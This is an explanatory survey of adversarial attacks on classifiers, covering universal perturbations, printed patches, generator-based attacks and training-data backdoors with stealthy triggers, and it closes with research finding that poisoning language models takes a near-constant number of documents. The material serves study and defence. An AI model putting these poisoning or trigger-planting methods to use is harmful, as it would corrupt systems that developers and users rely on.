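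These perturbations are not tiny, since an L2 distance of 30 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image changes each value by about 20 brightness levels. Gaziv and colleagues call the budget small because random changes of that size do not affect which animal people see. If most people see a cat in the altered image, it is unclear whether the image has fooled them or has become a picture of a cat, like the handwritten 3 that an attacker turns into a real 8. Elsayed and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and wrote that anyone trying to fool people who have unlimited time to look would need a better way to establish the true class than asking people.

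Later research has tested how closely networks agree with people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used images near networks' decision boundaries to shift individual people's choices. But other experiments show that adversarially trained networks still divide images into classes differently from people.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images that two such networks confidently classified differently. For example, one network might classify an image as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people chose between the two classes, with ten judging each image. The four networks agreed with them on 48.6 to 51.3 percent of trials, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice on about 86 percent.

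The design partly explains the low scores. Because the two networks always gave opposite answers, each human choice matched exactly one of them, so the average over the four networks had to be 50 percent. One network could still have scored far higher than the others, but none did. The results for 17 other robust networks, which had no part in creating the images, are easier to interpret. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. Networks that did better under attack did not clearly agree more with people.

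### Predictive patterns that people ignore

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offer an explanation for why a change can mean so much to a classifier and so little to a person. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the labels, whether or not people use it.
2. Standard datasets contain patterns that predict the labels well but that a small change to the input can reverse.
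3. Classifiers learn these patterns and rely on them.
4. People rely on other patterns, which the small change leaves intact.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that adversarial examples result from real regularities in the data, and that a classifier can be vulnerable even when its training has worked as intended.

The argument depends on a definition of these patterns, which Redgrave and Czajka restate for two classes. The label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature g is a function that assigns each input a number, with an average of zero across inputs. It is useful if the average of y × g(x) is positive, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most harmful allowed change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

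For example, suppose a faint texture scores +0.1 on every dog and −0.1 on every cat, while ear shape scores +1 or −1 and is right for 90 percent of animals. The averages of y × g(x) are 0.1 and 0.8, so both features are useful. If an attacker can move either score by 0.2, the averages fall to −0.1 and 0.6, so only ear shape is robust. But before the attack, the texture identifies every animal correctly while ear shape is wrong for 10 percent, so training for accuracy rewards using the texture.

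The main evidence comes from an experiment that trains a classifier on labels that look wrong:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and compute a small targeted change that makes an existing classifier predict "cat".
2. Label the altered image "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
3. Do the same for the whole training set, and train a new classifier only on these images.
4. Test the new classifier on unaltered images with their correct labels.

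The new classifier did well on unaltered images, even though nearly all of its training labels look wrong to a person. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to identify real cats.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two ways the researchers built the training set. In one version, they chose the target classes at random, so a person couldn't infer the label from what the image shows. In the other, the target depended on the original class. If every dog image is labeled "cat", for instance, the classifier could learn to call anything shaped like a dog a cat, and would then get real dogs wrong. The classifier still learned to classify unaltered images, even though the visible shapes in this training set were matched with the wrong labels.

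In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training data. Networks trained on the modified data were less vulnerable to attack but also less accurate on ordinary images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) adds that the theory can explain why attacks transfer between networks. If a pattern really predicts the label, different networks will learn it from similar data, and a perturbation that reverses it will fool them all.

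The experiment shows that some perturbations contain predictive patterns, but not that all of them do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit a blind spot in one network's weights instead of a pattern in the data. Nakkiran had already raised this objection in a 2019 reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. The same network can be vulnerable to both kinds of perturbation.

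The experiments with people also weaken the fourth premise. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, but Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations of 2 brightness levels slightly bias people's choices. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle statistics of natural images. People may therefore give these patterns little weight rather than none.

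### Features in superposition

A newer explanation attributes adversarial examples to how networks store what they have learned. Many researchers think a network represents each feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of a layer's internal values. A layer with 512 values can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class logits from a layer of that size, so some of its class directions must overlap. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

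Overlap causes interference, because the network's reading of one feature picks up a little of the others:

reading of feature j = activation of j + sum of (activation of i × overlap of i and j) over all other features i

On an ordinary input, few features are active, so their overlaps with the target feature add little to its reading. An attacker can activate many features at once. If 100 other features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each by only 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the reading. A person would see no sign of the target class, because the perturbation consists of traces of many unrelated features.

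Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 values. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. They then examined versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training. Superposition cannot be measured directly in such a network, so they trained a second network to separate its internal values into features. This worked better on the more robust versions, which suggests that they had less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as unaltered images.

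Gorton and Lewis also have an explanation for the experiment with relabelled images. They argue that a perturbation towards "cat" activates a mixture of features that are useful for real images, so a new network trained on it learns something useful too. The experiment is therefore compatible with both theories.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to predict adversarial perturbations. In a small linear network, the best attack changes each input value in proportion to how strongly it raises the target class's logit relative to the source class's. The researchers calculated this attack from the network's weights, and its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the attack PGD found, where 1 means identical directions. The transfer of attacks between networks rose from 5 to 98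 percent as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Attacks on image transformers with a narrow layer before the output also had the structure that the theory predicts.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause, and they present it as an addition to the theory of Ilyas and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it may be the main cause. A network with a separate direction for every feature could help settle the question. If superposition is the main cause, that network should be much harder to attack, but it would remain vulnerable if it relied on non-robust features, because those fragile patterns are in the data. Gorton and Lewis could test this only on their small networks, because they had no way to control superposition in a real one.

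## One function for every input

Most of the attacks so far solve a new optimisation problem for every input. An attacker can instead solve one problem in advance, using many example inputs, and obtain a function A that also works on new ones. This is a functional attack in NIST's sense. For a target class t, the attacker looks for the function that minimises

average of L(A(x), t) over a dataset, with every A(x) within the budget

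where L(A(x), t) is again the loss the classifier would have if t were the right answer. An untargeted version maximises the average of L(A(x), y), with y the true class of each input.

One shared function can do no better on this average than a separate attack for each input, because the separate attacks could make the same changes. The attacker accepts a weaker attack in exchange for speed. Once A exists, altering a new image takes no gradients and no queries to the classifier.

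### A fixed perturbation

The simplest function adds the same numbers to every image, so A(x) = x + δ. Researchers call δ a universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built one up from many small DeepFool steps:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take an image whose prediction δ does not yet change, and find the smallest extra step that moves x + δ across a decision boundary.
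3. Add the step to δ, then bring δ back within the budget.
4. Go through the images repeatedly until δ changes enough predictions.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet training images and an L-infinity budget of 10 brightness levels out of 255. On 50,000 other images, the perturbations changed 78 to 94 percent of predictions across six networks. With only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, the rate on GoogLeNet was still above 30 percent. On CaffeNet, a universal perturbation changed 85 percent of predictions, while random ones of equal L2 size changed 10 percent.

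These figures are fooling rates, the share of inputs whose prediction changes, whether or not the new prediction is wrong.

In the running example, one δ can change the prediction for many inputs. Adding (0, 1.2) to any input leaves A's logit unchanged, raises B's by 2.4 and lowers C's by 2.4. The input (3, 2) moves from A to B, and (0.5, 0.5) moves from C to B. The input (5, 1) stays in A because A's logit was 8 higher than B's. In a linear classifier, a universal perturbation therefore has the same effect as changing the constants in the logit formulas.

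Later methods are faster and stronger. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) updates δ with gradients from whole batches of images. Its loss pushes the logits of each altered image away from those of the original, so it needs no labels. The computation took about a minute instead of several hours, and the fooling rate was 90 to 97 percent on five networks.

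Universal perturbations also succeed less often when the attacker chooses the class. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) computed targeted universal perturbations for eight classes, with the same budget of 10 levels. Averaged over the eight classes, the perturbations changed 77 to 92 percent of predictions on five networks but produced the chosen class on only 47 to 75 percent of images. They rarely produced it on a network of a different design.

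More recently, researchers have tried to make universal perturbations work on more models and images. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* that earlier methods are limited because they optimise δ against a network with frozen weights and a fixed set of images. Their method varies both the weights and the images during optimisation.

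Retraining gives only partial protection. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues further trained the VGG-F network on images containing universal perturbations, the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation fell from 93.7 to 76.2 percent. A second round of training raised it to 80 percent.

### A visible patch

A patch replaces a small part of the image and leaves the rest unchanged. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) treats patches as a form of universal perturbation, with a limit on the patch's area instead of on the change to each pixel. The best-known example is the printed sticker of Brown and colleagues (2017), which made an image classifier predict "toaster".

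A patch can have a large effect because the attacker may change the covered pixels completely. Take the linear classifier from the discussion of the fast gradient sign method, in which the weights of two classes differ by 0.01 at each of 150,528 values. Changing every value by 2/255 moved the gap between the logits by 11.8. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers only 5 percent of the image, or 7,500 values. If the pixels underneath are mid-grey, each value can move by 0.5, and the gap moves by

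7,500 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 37.5

An attacker who puts a sticker in a scene cannot control exactly where it appears in the camera's picture, so they average the loss over random positions, angles and lighting as well as over images. Vassilev and colleagues call this technique expectation over transformation. They also describe black and white road-sign stickers that researchers optimised to work under varying physical conditions.

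Even faint universal perturbations behave somewhat like patches. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) cut random squares of 80 by 80 pixels out of targeted universal perturbations and tested each square alone. The most successful squares also looked most like the target class when magnified, with shapes such as a bird or a dog's head. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when the researchers shifted them horizontally or vertically, whereas the effect of perturbations computed for a single image fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

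### A generator network

The most flexible function is a second neural network, the generator G, which computes a different change for each image:

A(x) = x + G(x)

To train G, the attacker passes x + G(x) through the classifier, computes the loss, and adjusts G's weights while keeping the classifier's fixed. G's last layer can squash each output to between −1 and 1 and multiply it by ε, so that the change never exceeds ε in the L-infinity norm. After training, attacking a new image takes a single pass through G. A fixed perturbation is the special case in which G gives the same output for every image.

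In 2017, Baluja and Fischer trained a network that, according to *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017), turns an image directly into an adversarial one. Poursaeed and colleagues (2018) also used generators to produce universal perturbations. Zhang and colleagues report that the targeted version of Poursaeed's method made Inception-v3 predict the chosen class on 52 percent of images, compared with 53.4 percent for their own method, which uses no generator.

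Mopuri and colleagues gave their generator ten random numbers as input instead of an image. Each new set of numbers produces a new universal perturbation, so an attacker can make as many as they want. The average fooling rate ranged from 78 to 96 percent across seven networks.

Early targeted generators needed separate training for every target class. A 2025 generator by Gonçalves and colleagues avoids this by taking a picture of the target class as input. Its training loss compares the classifier's internal features for the altered image with those for the target picture, and uses no class labels. On classes left out of training, it succeeded 63 percent of the time with ResNet-50. An earlier generator that also receives a target picture succeeded 42 percent of the time, one guided by text descriptions 2.5 percent, and one guided by class labels less than 0.1 percent. These figures are for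 a budget of 16/255, so they are not directly comparable with the older ones for 10/255.

### How one function shifts the predictions

A success rate counts errors without showing which classes they land in. To measure bias, a tester compares how often the classifier predicts each class before and after the attack. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 400 photographs, 100 from each of four classes. A fixed, untargeted perturbation might then give these invented results:

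| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted ship | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 12 | 3 | 84 | 1 |
| Dog | 2 | 10 | 87 | 1 |
| Ship | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Truck | 1 | 1 | 70 | 28 |
| **All** | **15** | **14** | **341** | **30** |

The attack causes 250 errors, a success rate of 62.5 percent. In 241 of these errors, the classifier predicts "ship", although the attacker never chose that class. The share of "ship" among all predictions rises from 25 to 85.25 percent, and every other share falls. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the sum of the increases, here 60.25 percentage points. If the attack had spread the same 250 errors evenly, each class would still have 100 predictions and the distance would be zero.

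The same perturbation, used as an attack targeted at "ship", succeeds on 241 of the 300 photographs that do not show ships, or 80.3 percent. This rate is higher than the untargeted one because it excludes the 100 photographs of ships, which the perturbation never causes the classifier to mislabel.

Real universal perturbations can be more lopsided than this. In 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues, an untargeted perturbation changed 97.4 percent of the VGG-16 network's predictions. The network labelled 90.1 percent of all images "brain coral", though only 0.1 percent show it. The group's targeted perturbations of 2020 produced the chosen classes on only about 75 percent of images with VGG-16. An untargeted search can end at whichever class is easiest to reach, which probably explains much of the difference.

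Researchers call such a class dominant, and a perturbation may have several dominant classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the class that GoogLeNet assigned to most of its images after they were perturbed. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster pointed to one class.

Another measure is the number of classes that account for 95 percent of predictions. ImageNet's test images are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, so the count for a perfect classifier would be 950. Mopuri and colleagues counted 173 classes under the original universal perturbation and 257 under those from their generator, which they trained to produce varied effects. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) reports 212 for another generator. Both generator figures average predictions over ten perturbations. If each of the ten favours different classes, the average looks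 more diverse than any one of them.

More variety lowers the fooling rate somewhat. When Mopuri and colleagues gave variety less weight in training, the fooling rate on ResNet-50 rose from 76 to 89 percent, while the number of classes fell from 348 to 253.

A strong bias can also expose the attacker. Each altered photograph may look normal, but an operator who counts predictions would notice a sudden surge in images classified as brain coral. An attacker who alters only a few images avoids this.

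### Why a few classes dominate

Dominant classes also appear in attacks on audio classifiers. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked a classifier that sorts short recordings into ten command words, plus "silence" and "unknown". They computed ten untargeted perturbations with a method based on DeepFool, then repeated the experiment while forbidding steps towards the classes that had dominated.

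| Forbidden classes | Most common wrong answer (number of perturbations) | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | left (6), unknown (3), up (1) | 37.9% |
| left | unknown (9), up (1) | 34.9% |
| left and unknown | up (7), right (2), go (1) | 33.8% |

Blocking the dominant classes made other classes dominant and weakened the attack only slightly. An explanation therefore has to cover why some class dominates at all, as well as why a particular class does.

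Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Vadillo and colleagues tested this idea on audio by classifying a million random inputs. All of them were classified as "silence", a class that was never dominant. This rules out a simple link between dominance and how much of the input space a class occupies. But real recordings occupy a tiny part of that space, and the regions around them could be divided differently.

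Evidence from images also weakens that version. In a 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues, random noise changed 42.7 percent of VGG-16's predictions, but the network classified only 0.1 percent of the images as "brain coral". When the researchers computed the perturbation from images of a single class, switching to another class also changed the dominant class, even though the classifier's regions stayed the same.

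A second explanation is based on directions instead of volumes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest adversarial change for each of many images and found that these changes had much in common. They then added random mixtures of the 100 directions that best summarised the changes to new images. This fooled CaffeNet on 38 percent of images, compared with 10 percent for fully random changes of the same size. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) adds that decision boundaries tend to curve towards the images along certain shared directions, so a small step is enough to cross them.

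Shared directions explain why one perturbation can fool many images, but crossing a boundary could still lead to many different classes. Vadillo and colleagues, however, found no small set of directions that summarised the individual audio perturbations in the raw sound wave, yet universal perturbations still worked. The classifier first converts sound into frequencies, so any shared structure may appear only after that conversion.

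The linear example suggests why one perturbation would move inputs from many classes into a single class. A fixed δ adds the same amounts to the logits of every input, so inputs from all the other classes can move to the class whose logit increases most. Inputs already in that class stay there, since its lead over every other class can only grow. The speech classifier behaved much like this. The perturbation that favoured "up" fooled it on none of the "up" recordings, but on 67 percent of the "off" recordings. Neural networks are not linear, however, so this explanation needs evidence that the logits of a perturbation and an image combine in a similar way.

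### The perturbation as signal, the image as noise

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed that a universal perturbation contains the features a network responds to and that the image acts as background noise. Researchers usually describe an adversarial perturbation as the noise instead. To test the idea, Zhang's group gave a network the image alone, the perturbation alone, and their sum, then compared the lists of logits using the correlation coefficient, which is 1 if two lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation.

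They first checked the method by adding pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same class as one of the two photographs. In 96 percent of those cases, it was the photograph with the higher correlation.

When a targeted universal perturbation was added to an image, the logits of the sum correlated strongly with those of the perturbation and almost not at all with those of the image. With an untargeted universal perturbation, the perturbation's logits also had the higher correlation, but by a smaller margin. With a perturbation computed for a single image, the image's logits had the higher correlation, even though the network misclassified the sum. The idea therefore applies to universal perturbations, not to adversarial examples in general.

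In a more direct test, Vadillo and colleagues searched for perturbations that the speech classifier, given no other input, would confidently assign to a given class. The search used no recordings. When they added the perturbations to real recordings, the average fooling rate ranged from 17 percent for those aimed at "yes" to 33 percent for those aimed at "left". Between 83 and 96 percent of the errors went to the intended class. "Left" and "unknown", the usual dominant classes, gave the highest fooling rates. They conclude that a class dominates when the classifier is especially sensitive to its features. This does not explain why the classifier is more sensitive to "left" than to "yes".

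When Zhang and colleagues computed the perturbation from three unrelated datasets instead of ImageNet photographs, the attack succeeded almost as often. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the background has to resemble real photographs in some way. These results only partly support the idea that images are just noise, which implies that the attacker's choice of images should not matter.

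The evidence fits less well with another implication of the idea, that it should not matter which image receives the perturbation. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared the images that kept their original predictions under different universal perturbations for VGG-16. Two perturbations failed on 1,282 and 1,307 of the 50,000 images, and 1,028 images were in both groups. If the failures were unrelated, the overlap would be about 34. The resistant images tended to contain strong edges or repeated patterns, so an image's content also affects whether a perturbation works.

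Aiming directly for dominance produced a weaker attack in the 2021 study, although this account implies that a more dominant perturbation should produce a stronger one. A loss that makes the altered image's logits resemble the perturbation's fooled ResNet-152 on 80.2 percent of images, compared with 90.2 percent for the loss that only pushes the altered image away from the original. Dominance thus seems to be a common result of a successful universal attack, but aiming for it is not the best way to produce one.

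Universal perturbations also carry a different signal from ordinary adversarial examples. Park and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on ten groups of ImageNet classes, training new networks on images whose only clue to the label was a perturbation. With perturbations computed separately for each image, the new network classified 74.5 percent of unaltered test images correctly. With universal perturbations it classified 23.2 percent correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Accuracy generally fell as each perturbation had to work on more images, to 34.3 percent for 16 images and 21.8 percent for 32. A universal perturbation can therefore look more like its target class to a person and override the image in the attacked network, while containing less of what helps a new network recognise real members of that class.

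## Training data that ties a trigger to a class

To find a universal perturbation, an attacker has to search for a change that an existing classifier already responds to. An attacker who can alter the training data can instead choose a change before training, such as adding a small yellow square, so that the classifier learns to respond to it when the developers train it. This learned response is a backdoor, and the change that activates it is the trigger.

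Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, define a backdoored classifier by two conditions. Let x be an input with true class y, let A be the trigger function, and let t be the target class:

- f(x) = y
- f(A(x)) = t

The attacker wants the classifier to work normally on clean inputs but assign the target class t to any input with the trigger. Real classifiers do both only approximately, so researchers report two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs, usually from classes other than t, that it assigns to t.

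An attacker can also replace t with a label rule c that assigns a target to each true class. With the rule c(y) = y + 1, for example, the trigger makes the classifier label a 3 as a 4 and a 4 as a 5. A backdoor can also be untargeted. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the earliest study of such attacks on neural networks, tested all of these goals.

### A bias that appears only with the trigger

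Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, describe the poisoning itself as a function that acts on labelled examples:

P(x, y) = (A(x), c(y))

The trigger function changes the input, and the label rule changes the label. The attacker applies P to some of the training examples, and the developers train on the altered and unaltered examples together. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker altered.

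Suppose a training set has 50,000 images in ten equal classes. The attacker takes 500 images from the nine classes other than t, adds a small mark to each, and relabels them t.

| Training images | Number | Labelled t | Share labelled t |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before poisoning | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% |
| All, after poisoning | 50,000 | 5,500 | 11% |
| Without the mark | 49,500 | 5,000 | 10.1% |
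| With the mark | 500 | 500 | 100% |

Counting the labels shows class t's share growing by only one percentage point. But every marked image is labeled t, so the bias toward t depends on the mark. Accuracy on clean test images cannot reveal this bias because those images have no mark.

The deployed classifier's predictions may not reveal it either. If the attacker marks 10 of the next 10,000 inputs, the share of t among the predictions rises by at most 0.1 percentage points.

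Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, ran an experiment very close to this example. They put a fixed mark on 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images (1 percent) and relabelled them as the target class. The resulting classifier got 92.0 percent of clean test images right and assigned 100 percent of marked ones to the target class. They chose the 500 images at random from all ten classes, so about 50 already had the target label, and that label's share of the training set rose to about 10.9 percent instead of 11.

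### Why ordinary training learns the link

The running example shows how this happens if it gets a third input, m, which is 1 if the mark is present and 0 otherwise. Let the logit of class B include the mark with a weight w that starts at zero:

zB = 2x2 + w·m

The attacker adds a marked copy of the point (3, 2) to the training data and labels it B, although its true class is A. For an example labelled B, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is (P(B) − 1)m, where P(B) is the probability the classifier gives B. Here P(B) is 0.119, so the gradient is −0.881 and training raises w. Clean examples have m = 0, so their gradient is zero and they don't lower w again.

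Once w exceeds 2, the classifier assigns the marked point to B. If w reaches 10, the logits there are 6 for A, 14 for B and −5 for C. The classifier then assigns every marked input to B unless another class was ahead of B by 10 or more without the mark. The logits of unmarked inputs are unchanged, so clean accuracy does not change.

A few poisoned examples can have a large influence on training because the classifier initially gets them badly wrong. Suppose it has learned the 49,500 clean images with an average loss of 0.05, but gives t a probability of only 0.1 percent on the 500 marked images. Each marked image then has a loss of 6.9, so the marked images account for 58 percent of the total loss, although they are only 1 percent of the data. All 500 images share the mark, so learning to associate it with t reduces the loss on all of them.

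No input to a neural network is reserved for the mark, so the network has to learn to detect it from the pixels. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of a handwritten-digit network that responded specifically to the mark. In a traffic-sign network, they found groups of neurons in a late layer that were active only when the mark was present.

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks how a network's internal representations change during backdoor training on CIFAR-10. The representations of images containing the trigger quickly formed their own cluster, which later split into smaller clusters that reflected what the images showed. The network had therefore learned the trigger as a shortcut to the label but still registered the rest of the image.

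Wang and colleagues derive what the best possible classifier would learn from poisoned data. Let ρ be the poisoning rate, p(x) the density of clean images at x, q(x) the density of triggered images there, and μ(x) the probability of t according to a classifier trained on clean data. The poisoned classifier gives t the probability

[(1 − ρ)·p(x)·μ(x) + ρ·q(x)] / [(1 − ρ)·p(x) + ρ·q(x)]

If no clean image resembles x, p(x) is zero and the probability of t is 1, however low the poisoning rate. The classifier behaves as if the training data were clean when no triggered image resembles x, because q(x) is then zero.

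Between these extremes, clean images that happen to carry the trigger reduce the share of triggered images labelled t. Suppose 45 clean, correctly labelled images from the nine other classes carry the trigger by chance. Of the 545 triggered images from those classes, 500 are labelled t, or 91.7 percent. The share falls to 52.6 percent with 450 such clean images and to 10 percent with 4,500.

A trigger that occurs naturally also lowers clean accuracy. With 450 naturally marked images, t is still the most common label for marked images, so a classifier that predicts t for every marked image gets those 450 wrong. If the test images carry the mark equally often, its clean accuracy falls by about 0.9 percentage points. An attacker therefore has good reason to choose a trigger that is rare in ordinary data.

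### From visible marks to unaltered images

Gu and colleagues used visible marks as triggers. On MNIST, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in a corner that is always dark in ordinary digits. They tested the single pixel on all 90 pairs of source and target digits. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09 percent of marked digits.

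The next experiment used photographs of American traffic signs, which the network sorted into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified 90 to 94 percent of stop signs with a trigger as speed limits. It did the same, with 95 percent confidence, for a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it. In an untargeted version of the attack, the network classified only 1.3 percent of signs with a trigger correctly, compared with 82 percent for a network without the backdoor.

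The average clean accuracy was 87.1 to 90.2 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for the honest network. Accuracy fell more in the target class. On clean speed-limit signs, it dropped from 88.3 percent to 82.9 percent for the yellow-square backdoor and to 76.3 percent for the bomb backdoor. Testing each class separately might have raised suspicion.

The backdoor also partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took a version of the network with an untargeted backdoor and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. Its accuracy was 74.9 percent on clean signs and 61.6 percent on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7 and 70.2 percent.

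**Warping.** Later attacks used triggers that people are less likely to notice. Nguyen and Tran bend each image slightly with the same smooth distortion. This moves existing pixels instead of adding new content, so the result looks like an ordinary photograph. L-infinity distance is a poor measure of this change, as it is of any small shift of an image.

In one attack, researchers warped 10 percent of the training images and relabelled them as the target class. They applied different warps to another 20 percent but kept the correct labels, which taught the network to respond only to the chosen warp. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified 94.15 percent of clean images and 93.55 percent of images with other warps, while the attack succeeded on 99.55 percent of images with the chosen warp. The researchers also displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone,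 and the attack succeeded on 96 percent of the photographs.

In a test of whether people notice the warp, 40 participants who had learned how each attack works viewed a mixture of original and altered traffic signs. They mistook 38.6 percent of the warped signs for genuine ones, compared with 1.4 to 8.7 percent for four earlier kinds of trigger. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the warp was hard to see but still detectable.

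Nguyen and Tran's attacker controls the whole training process. The attack may be weaker when the developers do the training themselves. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 images with a warp and trained in the standard way. The trigger worked on only 60 to 64 percent of images.

**Input-dependent triggers.** Wang and colleagues propose an attack in which a generator network computes a different change for every image, as in some universal attacks. No value changes by more than 4/255. The changes are meant to make the image unlike any clean image in the classifier's internal representation, where p(x) is small and the trigger should dominate according to the formula. The attacker alters only the data and does not control the training. With 1 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, clean accuracy was 90.6 percent and the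 attack succeeded on every image.

**Changing only the labels.** *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang et al., 2025) considers an attacker who labels training images for the developers but cannot alter their pixels. The attacker finds a feature that some of the images already have, such as a certain background colour, and relabels those images as the target class t. The classifier learns to associate the feature with t. At test time, a generator adds the feature to any image the attacker chooses, so the attack still requires altered inputs.

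Because the trigger occurs naturally, ordinary test images may have it too, and the classifier then gets them wrong. As a result, earlier label-only attacks that succeeded on more than half of images often lowered clean accuracy by over 8 percentage points on average. Xu and colleagues reduced this loss by searching for a feature that is easy for a network to detect but has little to do with the classes. On CIFAR-10, their attack lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Relabelling 1 percent of the images outside the target class gave a success rate of 100 percent, and relabelling 0.1 percent, or 45 images, gave 98.5 percent.

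The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of feature. When Xu and colleagues relabelled the darkest 1 percent of images instead, it succeeded only 42.9 percent of the time. The attack was also less effective with more classes. On CIFAR-100, relabelling 0.1 percent of the images gave a success rate of 45.9 percent. The researchers gave the generator the true class of each test image, and did not test the attack when the attacker has to guess the class.

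The table compares the four approaches on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Change to training images | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mark | A small patch | 1% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Warping | One slight distortion | 10% | 94.15% | 99.55% |
| Input-dependent | A different faint pattern on each image | 1% | 90.6% | 100% |
| Labels only | None | 0.9% | Less than 0.5 points below normal | 100% |

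The clean accuracies come from different networks and training methods, so only the fixed mark and the input-dependent trigger, which Wang and colleagues tested together, can be compared directly. Xu and colleagues calculate their poisoning rate as a share of the images outside the target class, but the table shows it converted to a share of the whole dataset.

A clean-label version of the attack changes images but not labels. The attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to t, and distorts them so that their normal features are less useful for classification. In experiments, Liu and colleagues altered 10 or 25 percent of the target class (1 or 2.5 percent of CIFAR-10), and the network came to rely mainly on the trigger for these images.

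### The share or the number of poisoned examples

Faint triggers generally need more poisoned data than obvious ones. Wang and colleagues compared several attacks on CIFAR-10 at three poisoning rates. Blended lays a faint picture over the whole image, SSBA hides a different pattern in each image, and BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colours.

| Attack | Success at 5% | Success at 1% | Success at 0.5% |
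|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed mark) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 100% | 97.4% | 92.0% |
| SSBA | 98.1% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| BppAttack | 98.3% | 12.8% | 5.1% |
| DSA (input-dependent) | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

Experiments like these cannot show whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned images or their number. The dataset always has 50,000 images, so halving the share also halves the number, from 500 to 250. The difference is important for larger datasets, where an attacker has to poison more examples if success depends on the share, but not if it depends on the number.

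Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the training text. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents regardless of dataset size, so the share of poisoned documents needed was about 43 times smaller in the largest dataset than in the smallest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training.

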